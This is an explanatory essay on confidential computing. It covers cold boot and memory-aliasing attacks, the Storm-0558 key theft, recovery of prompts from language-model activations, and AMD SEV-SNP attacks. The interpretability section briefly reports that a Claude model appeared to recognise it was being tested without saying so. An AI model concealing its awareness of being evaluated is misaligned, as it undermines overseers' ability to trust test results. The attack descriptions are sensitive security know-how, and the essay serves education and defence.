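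Encryption programs often keep the whole schedule in memory to save time. Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, used this to write a search program called keyfind. For a 128-bit key, it treats the 176 bytes starting at each byte of memory as a possible schedule and counts the bits that break the rule. The rule determines 40 of the 44 words, or 1,280 bits, so random data would satisfy it only once in 2¹²⁸⁰ tries. The program can therefore detect a real schedule even if quite a few of its bits are wrong.

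The method found keys in commercial programs whose source code the researchers didn't have. For RSA, a cipher with separate public and private keys, they searched for the first few bytes of the standard format for storing private keys. On a computer running the Apache web server, the search found several copies of the server's private key and no false matches.

Extra copies make the search even easier. Loop-AES, a disk encryption program for Linux, kept a second copy of each key schedule with every bit inverted, to prevent the memory chips from retaining a long-term imprint of the key. Few other programs store such pairs, so the inverted copy helps an attacker identify the keys and repair errors in them.

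### What a finished program leaves behind

Ending a program does not necessarily remove its data from the host. Dunn, Lee and colleagues, in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Machine*, looked for leftover data on Linux computers with a security patch called PaX, which is supposed to erase memory when programs release it. In one test they browsed the web in Chrome's private mode inside a virtual machine, then closed the browser and shut down the virtual machine. The host's memory still contained complete network packets, including addresses and web headers.

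They also ran the office program LibreOffice in a guest on a host that had never had it installed. After the guest shut down, names from a LibreOffice library remained in the host's cache of disk data, which was enough to show that someone had used the program.

PaX missed these traces because it did not erase the kernel's packet buffers and because the disk cache had not released its memory. Even a perfect version of PaX would miss data held by services that keep running after a program ends. The researchers recovered images of an SSH session, a PDF document and a web page from the service that draws windows on the screen, although the programs that had displayed them were no longer running. They also recovered up to six seconds of a Skype call from the sound service. The screen and sound results matter mostly for desktop computers, but cloud servers also have network buffers and disk caches.

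Dunn and his co-authors built a system, Lacuna, that runs private sessions in a virtual machine and erases their traces afterwards. The virtual machine communicates with the screen, sound card and network through "ephemeral channels". Some of these connect it directly to a device, so that the host's software never handles the data. Others encrypt the data on its way through the host and destroy the key at the end. This reduces the code that handles readable data from millions of lines to hundreds. In their tests, Lacuna added about 20 percentage points to processor use.

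Lacuna protects against someone who seizes the computer after the session, even if that person then controls all of its software. During the session, it relies on an honest host. It would therefore help a customer whose provider suffers a break-in a week later, but it would not stop the provider from reading the guest's memory while the session is running.

### Memory without power

Data stays in memory for longer after a computer is switched off than most people assumed in 2008. A bit in ordinary memory is a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer renews it many times a second. Without power, the charge fades gradually. Halderman and colleagues filled the memory of six computers, made between 1999 and 2007, with a test pattern and cut the power. At normal temperatures, the memory that faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average.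 Newer memory generally faded faster.

Cold slows the leakage. The researchers cooled the chips to about −50 °C by spraying them with an upside-down can of compressed-air duster. At that temperature, typically fewer than 1% of the bits had changed after ten minutes without power. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, only 0.17% of the bits in one memory module had changed.

An attacker with physical access can use those minutes to restart the computer with a tiny program that copies its memory, or to move the memory chips to another computer. Copying one gigabyte took about four minutes with a USB drive and about 30 seconds over a fast network connection. Cloud operators don't need to do this to read an ordinary guest's memory. Cold boot attacks matter when someone, such as a laptop thief or an intruder in a data centre, has the hardware but not the passwords.

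Some bits in the copy may be wrong, and a key with even one wrong bit is useless. The key schedule also helps correct these errors, because each part of the key affects many other words in the schedule. The researchers could reconstruct a 128-bit AES key in a fraction of a second when 15% of the charged bits were lost, and they recovered about half of the keys within 30 seconds when 30% were lost.

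They used these methods to defeat five disk encryption systems, including Microsoft's BitLocker, Apple's FileVault and TrueCrypt. Their automated attack on BitLocker took about 25 minutes on a laptop with two gigabytes of memory. In BitLocker's default mode, the attack worked even if the laptop had been off for a long time, because the computer loaded the disk keys at startup, before anyone entered a password.

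Software can make a key harder to recover while the key isn't in use. Halderman and his co-authors suggested filling a large area of memory with random data *R* and storing *K* ⊕ *H*(*R*) in place of the key *K*, where *H* is a function that condenses the data into a short, unpredictable value. Anyone who has *R* intact can recover *K*, but a few faded bits in *R* change *H*(*R*) completely. The researchers acknowledged that this does little for a key in active use, which has to be somewhere in memory. It also does nothing against a hypervisor, because a hypervisor reads *R* without errors.

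### The key Microsoft lost

Computers often write snapshots of their own memory to disk. When a program fails, the system may save the program's memory in a file called a crash dump so that engineers can look for the cause. Any key in that memory can end up in the file, which can then be copied to less secure machines.

In 2023 Microsoft thought it had lost an important key this way. That May and June, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, said the group had links to China. The group's victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and it took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

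Microsoft's login service issues tokens, which are digitally signed statements of who a user is, and its mail service accepts tokens with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key from 2016, so the group could make its own tokens and didn't need passwords or access to its victims' computers. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's checks let the group open the accounts of companies and government departments too.

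Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) gave an account of how Storm-0558 got the key. A signing system crashed in April 2021. Crash dumps were supposed to leave out keys, but the dump from this crash included the key because of a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of events. Staff moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, and scans failed to detect the key. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to the dump. Microsoft no longer had logs that could confirm the theft, so it called this the most probable explanation.

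On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key was in it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that operational errors had let the key leave that environment and that the group had reached it through an engineer's account.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had considered 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Soon after publishing its September account, Microsoft realised that parts of it were wrong. It told the Board in November, but corrected the account publicly only after the Board asked repeatedly. The group may have obtained the key from the crash dump, but there is no direct evidence that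 it did.

These customers had trusted an operator that was not trying to spy on them, but their email was still stolen because the operator failed to protect its own key. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, detected the theft when it noticed unusual entries in a log of mailbox access. At the time, Microsoft supplied that log only with a more expensive licence.

### Memory that misreports its size

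On Windows computers, Microsoft uses a hypervisor to protect secrets from the main operating system. The hypervisor separates the ordinary Windows kernel from a smaller "secure kernel" with higher privileges. *Analysis of Windows Secure Kernel security bugs* (Jagt, 2025) explains that this separation is meant to limit the harm when an attacker takes over the ordinary kernel. Even an administrator should be unable to read the secure kernel's memory.

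That protection depends on the memory hardware. Collins, Chothia and colleagues (2026), in *Download More RAM*, defeated it using only software. A small chip on each memory module reports the module's capacity to the computer, and on some consumer modules software can rewrite this chip. The attackers double the reported capacity and restart the computer, which then uses addresses for memory that doesn't exist. Each of these addresses leads to a cell that already has another address.

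Suppose a computer has 16 gigabytes of memory but is set up as if it had 32, and its hypervisor bars the ordinary kernel from the page containing address 0x1a90c3a10. In the simplest arrangement, each address in the false upper half leads to the same memory cell as an address in the real lower half. Adding 16 gigabytes, or 0x400000000, to the blocked address gives 0x5a90c3a10, which leads to the same cell. The hypervisor's page tables block the first address, but they treat the second as a different piece of memory and may allow the ordinary kernel to use it. If they do, an attacker can use that kernel to read and change the protected data, even though the page tables are working as intended.

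According to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026), the researchers read secrets from Windows' most strongly isolated programs, switched off antivirus software and re-enabled hundreds of drivers that Microsoft had banned for known weaknesses. They also wrote a script that changes the memory chip, restarts the computer and disables the antivirus software with no further action by the user. Help Net Security's *Windows 11's strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* notes that the attacker needs privileged access to begin with, but this protection was meant to stop such attackers.

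The researchers found unprotected modules from Corsair, G.Skill and ADATA, which together have 55% of the market for high-performance consumer memory. The share of exposed modules may be smaller, since some G.Skill products, for example, had enough write protection to block the attack.

Microsoft issued a patch in April 2026 that Collins and colleagues describe as a partial mitigation. The University of Birmingham says that computers with Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a machine, are safe from the attack in its current form. Corsair now offers customers a tool for turning on write protection.

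The problem extends beyond Windows. In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) started from an ordinary program with no access to the kernel and used duplicate memory addresses on ARM processors to compromise both the Linux kernel and TrustZone, ARM's trusted execution environment.

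## A language model on its provider's processors

The owner of the bicycle agent could leave the bargaining to a language model. She writes "Pay up to 900 euros for this bicycle" and sends the message to a company that runs the model in a data centre. Her limit is now on processors that the company owns or rents. As with the virtual machine, whoever controls the host can read what it holds. But a language model is relatively little code and a great many numbers, and for most of those numbers nobody has anything like the debugging information that closed the semantic gap for the Linux kernel.

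### What the host holds

The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. They are the same for every user and don't change while the model is in use. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model published by Meta, has about eight billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each.

The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers, and the lists pass through 32 layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones. The numbers passed between layers are called activations, or hidden states. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

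The model writes its answer one token at a time. The software keeps some results for all the earlier tokens in a cache so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache holds 65,536 numbers per token, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens takes about 130 megabytes. Many models also write out some reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is ordinary text, and the model processes it the same way as the prompt.

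This state contains the secrets of two owners. The weights belong to the developer, who may have spent a great deal on training them, and the prompt belongs to the user. The table shows what each party can read when a developer offers its model as an online service on ordinary rented machines.

| | Developer | Cloud operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer publishes them |
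| Prompt and answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activations and cache | Yes | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes | All, some or none, depending on the service |

The user has the worst view. As *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out, people who use a model this way can't see its parameters or its inner workings, while their prompts reach the provider word for word. The cloud operator's "yes" means that it has the access, not that it uses it. A developer with its own data centre is also the operator. If the developer lets another company host the model, that company has the activations and the developer may see none of them. Someone who runs a published model at home can read everything. (Some AI services use protected hardware to shut out the operator, which changes the second column.)

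### Activations without the text

A provider that has the prompt as text doesn't need the activations to find the 900-euro limit. Activations matter more when they are sent or stored without the text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) give several examples in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*. A phone might run the first layers of a model and send only the activations to a server, which runs the rest. A search system might store the activations of confidential documents to save time later. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) covers systems that split a model's layers among several participants' computers, so that each participant receives activations from another.

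In all these arrangements, the activations are not a form of encryption, even though nobody can read thousands of decimal numbers. They might be expected to lose information, because language models repeatedly rescale their lists of numbers. A typical rescaling step turns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) into the same list, so nobody can tell from the result which of the two went in.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this loss almost never makes two prompts indistinguishable. In the standard kind of language model, where each token can draw only on earlier ones, different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. This means that the map from prompts to activations is injective.

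The proof takes two different prompts, *s* and *s*′, and treats the weights *θ* as the variable. If *r* is the list of activations at the last token, the squared distance between the two results is

*h*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*; *θ*) − *r*(*s*′; *θ*)‖².

The prompts collide when this distance is zero. Because the model's components are smooth (specifically, real-analytic) functions, *h* is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights that has no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. The researchers ruled out the first possibility by constructing weights that keep the two prompts apart. Training starts from random weights, which have zero chance of landing in a set with no volume. The last step is to show that training can't squash a region with volume into such a set.

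The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, smooth components, random starting weights and a finite number of training steps of limited size. Its conclusion can fail if someone sets the weights by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical lists of numbers. The proof also doesn't cover models whose weights have been rounded to a few bits.

Some researchers describe language models as not invertible. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that this depends on which inputs are allowed. If the input can be any list of numbers, an attacker may find one that gives nearly the right output but looks nothing like the original input. This problem goes away if the input has to be real text.

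The theorem gives identical activations a probability of zero, but it doesn't establish how far apart the activations are, and a real computer would round two lists that differ only in the fortieth decimal place to the same numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances. They ran 100,000 prompts through several models and compared all pairs, about five billion per model. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. Rounding the weights to eight or four bits didn't produce any either.

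### Working out the prompt

An attacker who knows that only one prompt fits the activations still has to find it. GPT-2, an older model that OpenAI published, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try them all.

Nikolaou and his co-authors wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt one token at a time from the model's weights and the activations at every position in some layer. The first token's activations depend only on that token, so the algorithm tries different tokens until the model produces the same activations. If "Pay" matches, it then tries "Pay" followed by each possible second token, finds that "Pay up" matches, and continues until it reaches "900". For a 20-token prompt, this takes at most 20 × 50,257 attempts, or about a million. The algorithm usually needs far fewer, because it uses the remaining mismatch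 to choose which tokens to try first.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including some random strings of tokens. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour. The researchers also tested larger models with weights rounded to four bits, using 50 prompts of ten tokens. SIPIT again made no mistakes, and took about 112 seconds per prompt for Mistral 7B and 549 for Llama 3.1 8B.

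The theorem concerns only the last token's activations, while SIPIT uses the activations of every token. An attacker who has only the last token's activations can in principle recover the whole prompt, but the researchers left finding an efficient method to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski tried a different search on GPT-2 in 2026. At each step, their program adjusts a made-up list of numbers, instead of testing real tokens, until the model's output matches the target. It then looks for the nearest real token. With its most thorough settings, it recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the new method took 30.6.

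The two researchers also found that when the program picks a wrong token, the mismatch between the model's activations and the stolen ones jumps, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger. An attacker can therefore tell that a recovery has failed without knowing the original text. Most of the mistakes were in common little words such as prepositions, while the program recovered content words almost perfectly. In the bicycle owner's message, it would be more likely to get "for" wrong than "bicycle". The researchers concluded that GPT-2's last-layer activations are as sensitive as the text itself.

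### Shuffled activations

Someone who has to send activations to an untrusted host might disguise them first. Cryptographic methods let several computers run a model together without any of them seeing the prompt, but they are thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Much of that time goes to a few steps that involve more than adding and multiplying. Several research groups therefore proposed letting the host do these steps on readable numbers shuffled into a secret order.

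In one of these schemes, STIP, the developer shuffles the model's weights and gives the user a matching shuffle for the prompt's numbers. The host applies the shuffled weights to the shuffled activations and returns a shuffled answer, which the user puts back in order. Like the secret number base in the 1978 loan example, the shuffle is an encoding that the host can compute on without decoding. A list of 4,096 numbers has more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, and the designers of these schemes argued that nobody could try them all.

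*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) assumes an honest-but-curious operator and shows that an attacker doesn't need to. The preprint, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), describes the attack in detail.

Without any shuffling, the attack resembles SIPIT. The attacker guesses one token at a time and compares activations, first trying the words that the model under attack predicts are likely to come next. This cuts the average number of guesses per token from half the vocabulary to about 100, and a 50-token prompt takes around two minutes. The attacker accepts a close match instead of an exact one because graphics processors add numbers in varying order and round them slightly differently each time. In tests with 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, the attack perfectly recovered every prompt from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google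 model, and at least 99.7% of them from Llama 3.1 8B, whichever of six layers the activations came from.

Shuffling the numbers within a list changes their order but not their values, so the attacker sorts both lists before comparing them. Suppose the host sees (0.8, 0.3, −1.2). The attacker tries "800" and gets (0.5, −0.9, 0.1), then tries "900" and gets (0.3, −1.2, 0.8). Sorted from lowest to highest, the host's list and the list for "900" are both (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8), while the list for "800" is (−0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The attacker can find this match without knowing how the user shuffled the numbers.

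Some schemes also shuffle the order of the tokens. This doesn't help much either, because exactly one list depends on only the first token, exactly one depends on only the first two, and so on. The attacker compares each guess with all the remaining lists and removes the list that matches.

When both kinds of shuffling were used together, Thomas and colleagues perfectly recovered between 99.0% and 99.9% of the prompts from Gemma and between 97.6% and 98.9% from Llama, depending on the layer. They concluded that STIP and two similar schemes, PermLLM and Centaur, are insecure. STIP and Centaur hide the table that turns tokens into numbers from the host, but many models reuse that table in their last layer, which the host has in shuffled form. If a model doesn't reuse the table, the researchers argue, the host could build its own by watching many requests.

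The STIP and Centaur papers also offered a mathematical argument based on distance correlation, a measure of how strongly two sets of data depend on each other. They argued that shuffled activations are on average less correlated with the input than a single-number summary of the input would be, and assumed that nobody could recover the input from one number. That assumption may not hold if an attacker has a list of candidates, since one sufficiently precise number might distinguish 128,000 tokens. The argument also treats each token separately, whereas the attack depends on how later tokens build on earlier ones.

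### Adding noise

Thomas and colleagues then tested whether small random changes to Gemma would stop their attack. They measured the overlap between the recovered text and the original on a scale from 0 to 1, at the layer where the attack worked best. They also checked how well the altered model performed on a general benchmark.

| Change | Overlap without shuffling | Overlap with both kinds of shuffling | Benchmark performance |
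|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Slight noise in the input numbers | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Ten times as much noise | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random list placed before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

(The scores above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation.)

None of the changes protects activations that are in their original order. Even enough noise to ruin the model leaves most of the text recoverable. Combining slight noise with shuffling protected the text much better, and the model worked as well as before. The researchers caution that this shows only that their own attack fails, and a better one might succeed. The shuffling schemes had looked safe for the same reason until someone found an attack that worked.

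The published version, *Hidden No More*, presents another approach, called Cascade, which splits the prompt's tokens among several hosts so that no single host has the activations for the whole text. The researchers report that it withstands their attack and earlier ones while using a reasonable amount of computing and communication. It depends on the hosts staying separate, because hosts that pool their shares have all the activations.

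Work on both sides has continued in 2026. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (2026) proposes a new disguise and cites the attack on shuffling. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, note that most earlier work on models split between a user and a server studied how prompts leak, and they also study how the model's responses leak. In the bicycle case, these responses would include the offers the model drafts.

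### Knowing the prompt without understanding the model

All these attacks recover what someone typed but reveal almost nothing about what the model does with it. An operator who recovers "Pay up to 900 euros" knows the limit, but not whether the model is about to accept an offer of 870 or hold out for less. The information that settles this is in the weights and activations, and the operator can copy all those numbers without knowing what any of them represents.

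Interpretability research tries to work this out. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the field's successes and setbacks. Researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats, and didn't find them. In 2023 they had some success with combinations of neurons. By 2024 and 2025 researchers had found that different teams got different maps of the same model, and that a combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

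The pessimism may be excessive. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that neurons in modern models are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, suggested that about 90% of the neuron-level units had one main function. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the claim, calls the work important but partly overstated, and says it is unlikely to solve interpretability soon. Even with a correct label for every neuron, researchers would still have to work out how billions of connections between neurons produce a particular answer.

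Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning covers only part of what it computes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, so anyone who wants to know how it got to an answer has to look at its activations as well.

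### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers have had more success translating activations into text than explaining the whole mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

The method uses two more copies of the model. The first receives a list of activations and writes a short description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together and reward them when the reconstruction is close. If it is close, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations.

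This method avoids the need for correct answers to train on, which nobody has. But the training score measures how well the second copy rebuilds the numbers, not how many of the description's statements are true. Nothing in the training directly rewards descriptions for being accurate or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on wording that lets the second copy rebuild the numbers but misleads a person.

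The researchers therefore tested the descriptions separately. Across three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They included characteristics of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context even if the user hadn't stated them. When the researchers examined Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers supported this with other methods. In another test, AI agents had to investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

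The findings about gender and occupation matter for privacy because a translation tool may show an operator what the model has inferred about the user, while prompt recovery gives the operator the user's words. The researchers have released their training code, along with finished translators for several popular open models, so a company that hosts one of those models wouldn't have to develop the method itself. For an unpublished model, the company would need to copy the weights and train its own translator.

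Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitors that run while customers use its models. Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A safety monitor has to catch rare and serious failures without raising too many false alarms. An operator who wants to profile users can use much less reliable tools, because a guess about someone's occupation is useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

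## A confidential virtual machine under a distrusted operator

The cloud provider and the company running the language model could both find the bicycle agent's limit because their machines held it in readable form. Some server processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt a virtual machine's memory and block the hypervisor from accessing it. The customer can still install an ordinary operating system and programs in this confidential virtual machine. AMD's current version, SEV-SNP, treats the hypervisor as fully untrusted. Microsoft Azure, AWS and Google Cloud all use it, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024).

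### Encrypted memory and a table of owners

Singh's *SEV-SNP OVERVIEW*, an AMD presentation, lists the stages in which the company built up the protection. The first version, SEV, encrypted a guest's memory. SEV-ES also encrypted its registers, which the hypervisor could otherwise read whenever the guest paused. SEV-SNP, which arrived in server processors in 2021, was also meant to stop the hypervisor from changing the guest's memory.

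The memory controller, the part of the processor that exchanges data with the memory chips, does the encryption. Each virtual machine has its own key, which the hypervisor doesn't have. Suppose the agent's limit is still at host physical address 0x1a90c3a10. When the agent reads it, the controller decrypts the bytes and returns 84 03 00 00, but the host's kernel gets ciphertext from the same address.

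Encryption alone does not prevent replay, as Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde explain in *BREAKFAST*. The ciphertext depends on the key, the address and the data, but not on the time. Suppose the owner sets the limit to 1,200 euros and later lowers it to 900. A hypervisor that kept a copy of the earlier ciphertext could write it back to the same address, where it would decrypt correctly as 1,200.

SEV-SNP is meant to prevent this with the reverse map table, or RMP, which records the owner of each page of physical memory and the guest address where the owner uses it. The entry for page 0x1a90c3 would list the agent's virtual machine and guest page 0x4d2e7. After translating an address, the hardware checks the access against this entry. If the hypervisor tries to write to the page, the hardware blocks the write because the hypervisor isn't the owner. If the hypervisor edits its own page tables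 so that guest page 0x4d2e7 maps to another physical page, the entry for that page won't match, and the access fails too. A similar check keeps devices such as network cards out of the guest's memory.

The table restrains the hypervisor only if the hypervisor can't control it. AMD's processors therefore contain a small separate computer, the Platform Security Processor, which runs only firmware that AMD has signed. It starts before the main processor cores, sets up the table, gives the memory controller its keys and creates each confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor can request these operations but can't carry them out itself.

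### Sending the secret last

An owner who rents such a machine still has to find out whether she got one. The operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and call it confidential, or start a confidential one with an altered agent inside. AMD's slides on attestation describe a launch that deals with both. For the bicycle agent it would go roughly like this:

1. The owner sends the provider a starting image that contains the agent but not the limit. The hypervisor loads it into memory, so the operator can read the image and could also change it.
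2. The security processor computes a measurement, which is a short digest of the initial memory. Any change to the image would produce a different digest. It also records the guest's policy, including whether the hypervisor may use debugging commands on this machine.
3. The virtual machine starts, creates a new pair of keys and asks for a report. The security processor puts the measurement and the policy in the report and signs it with a key unique to the chip, which AMD has certified.
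4. The owner checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one she expects. She rejects the report if it allows debugging or shows outdated firmware.
5. If everything is in order, she encrypts the limit with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

In the fifth step, she has to be sure that the public key really comes from the machine in the report. The report has a field for data that the guest supplies, as Automata's *AMD SEV-SNP* notes, so the guest can put a fingerprint of its public key there. The request for the report and the report itself are encrypted between the guest and the security processor, so the hypervisor that carries them can refuse to deliver them but can't usefully alter them.

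Farmer and his co-authors argued that an agent can't carry a usable key to an untrusted host. This agent instead makes its key after it arrives. When the owner sends the limit, it still becomes part of the program's state, but that state is now in memory that the operator isn't supposed to be able to decrypt.

The report describes the machine as it was at launch. It can't show whether the agent has a bug, whether anything has changed since launch, or how many copies are running. An operator could launch the same genuine image ten times and get ten valid reports. If the owner's server automatically sends the limit to every machine that passes the check, the operator can make a different offer to each copy and find the limit without rewinding anything. The owner can prevent this by keeping count of the machines she has sent the limit to.

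### What the operator still controls

The table compares an ordinary virtual machine with one under SEV-SNP when everything works as AMD intended.

| What the operator might do | Ordinary virtual machine | SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Read the guest's memory | Yes | Ciphertext at most |
| Change the guest's memory | Yes | No |
| Start an altered program | Yes | Yes, but the measurement changes |
| Delay or stop the guest | Yes | Yes |
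| See which memory pages the guest uses | Yes | Yes |
| See whom the guest contacts, and when | Yes | Yes |

The hypervisor still decides when the guest runs and for how long. It also handles interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. *HECKLER* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) showed that a hypervisor could break a guest's confidentiality and integrity by sending it interrupts at the wrong moments.

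The hypervisor can learn which page the guest is using by withdrawing pages and seeing which ones the guest tries to access. Suppose the agent's code for accepting an offer is on one page and its code for refusing is on another. The operator then knows the agent's decision slightly before the agent announces it. This matters little, since the seller is about to hear the answer anyway. It is much worse if a program takes one path when a bit of its secret key is 0 and another when the bit is 1. A copy of AMD's threat-model table on the website Rust Digger lists this kind of observation among the attacks SEV-SNP doesn't prevent, along with spying through the processor's cache and its performance counters. Careful programmers can write cryptographic code that takes the same path whatever the key is, but few people write shopping agents that way.

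The operator can learn from ciphertext without decrypting it. Suppose the agent stores a 1 at some address when it decides to accept and a 0 when it decides to refuse, while the neighbouring bytes stay the same. The operator sees one of two ciphertexts at that address. After watching the agent send one refusal, the operator knows which ciphertext means "refuse" and can read every later decision. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) went further by using the hypervisor's ability to move encrypted pages in memory. Other researchers have used visible ciphertext to recover the weights of neural networks and their users' inputs. An optional feature called ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted bytes.

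The owner also has to trust everything that enforces the rules. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, lists the trusted parts as the hardware, its microcode (the processor's built-in low-level code), the security processor's firmware and the guest's own image. If the guest runs Linux, the image includes the whole kernel, and an intruder who breaks into the guest over the network sees the memory decrypted. The owner can choose what goes into the image but not what goes into AMD's parts, and AMD (2020) introduced the design with a warning that readers should treat each protection as a goal rather than a guarantee.

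### Intel's version and the cost in speed

Intel's equivalent, TDX, also shuts out the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware and gives the owner a signed report. The main difference is that Intel's trusted code runs on the main processor cores rather than on a security processor like AMD's. This code is signed by Intel and checks that the firmware has configured the machine correctly.

This has spared TDX some of AMD's problems, but it's hard to say how many. Schlüter and his colleagues also wanted to test Intel's checks but gave up because Intel doesn't document them. They cite a review of TDX by Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. The team considered malicious firmware and found no weakness there, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code. The Heckler researchers attacked both companies' designs. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and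 colleagues showed that an operator who can attach hardware to the memory bus can also break into both.

The protection usually slows programs down only a little. Phoronix's *Evaluating The Performance Cost To AMD SEV-SNP On EPYC 9005 VMs* (2026) puts the typical overhead at 2 to 10%. Programs that use the network heavily lose more, because devices can't reach the guest's private memory and the guest has to copy data through a shared area. On AMD machines, the measured overhead for such programs was 21 to 28% compared with ordinary virtual machines. *Confidential VMs Explained* (2024), a comparison of AMD's and Intel's designs, also found effects on boot time and memory management, and inefficiency when the processor switches between guest and hypervisor. The bicycle agent spends most of its time waiting for sellers to reply, so its owner probably wouldn't notice the slowdown.

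### The ownership table that stayed empty

A large server processor consists of several chips in one package. AMD connects them with a network called the Infinity Fabric, which sends each memory request either to the memory chips or to a device such as a graphics card. When the server starts, the motherboard's firmware provides many of the routing rules the network needs, since it has the details of the board and whatever is plugged into it.

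Under SEV-SNP, the operator controls the motherboard's firmware. AMD's design treats this firmware as untrusted, and AMD's slides list misconfiguring the platform as something a hostile provider can do. The security processor is therefore supposed to check the configuration before it turns on the protection.

Schlüter and his co-authors at ETH Zurich found that, during this check, the security processor didn't verify that the firmware had locked the routing rules. They also found that when the security processor wrote to memory, the network checked the rules for devices before the rules for memory, contrary to what they expected from AMD's documentation. Either problem might have been harmless alone, but together they let malicious firmware and a malicious hypervisor divert the security processor's writes.

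The Fabricked attack diverts the security processor's writes while the processor sets up the ownership table, so the table stays unchanged. The security processor still reports that it has set up SEV-SNP successfully. The hypervisor can then write its own entries in the table that was supposed to restrict it.

The researchers assumed an operator who controls the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware but can't open the server or run the guest one instruction at a time. They tested the attack on an AMD EPYC server with an ASRock motherboard that accepts modified firmware. Many motherboards reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, but the researchers point out that SEV-SNP doesn't depend on this check and that large cloud providers often have their own boards.

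In one demonstration, researchers turned on debugging for a virtual machine after its owner had checked the attestation report, which had correctly shown that debugging was off. The guest could not detect the change. The hypervisor could then use the security processor to decrypt any part of the guest's memory or write to it. All 1,006 runs of the attack eventually succeeded, taking 1.59 milliseconds on average, including retries that the guest also could not detect.

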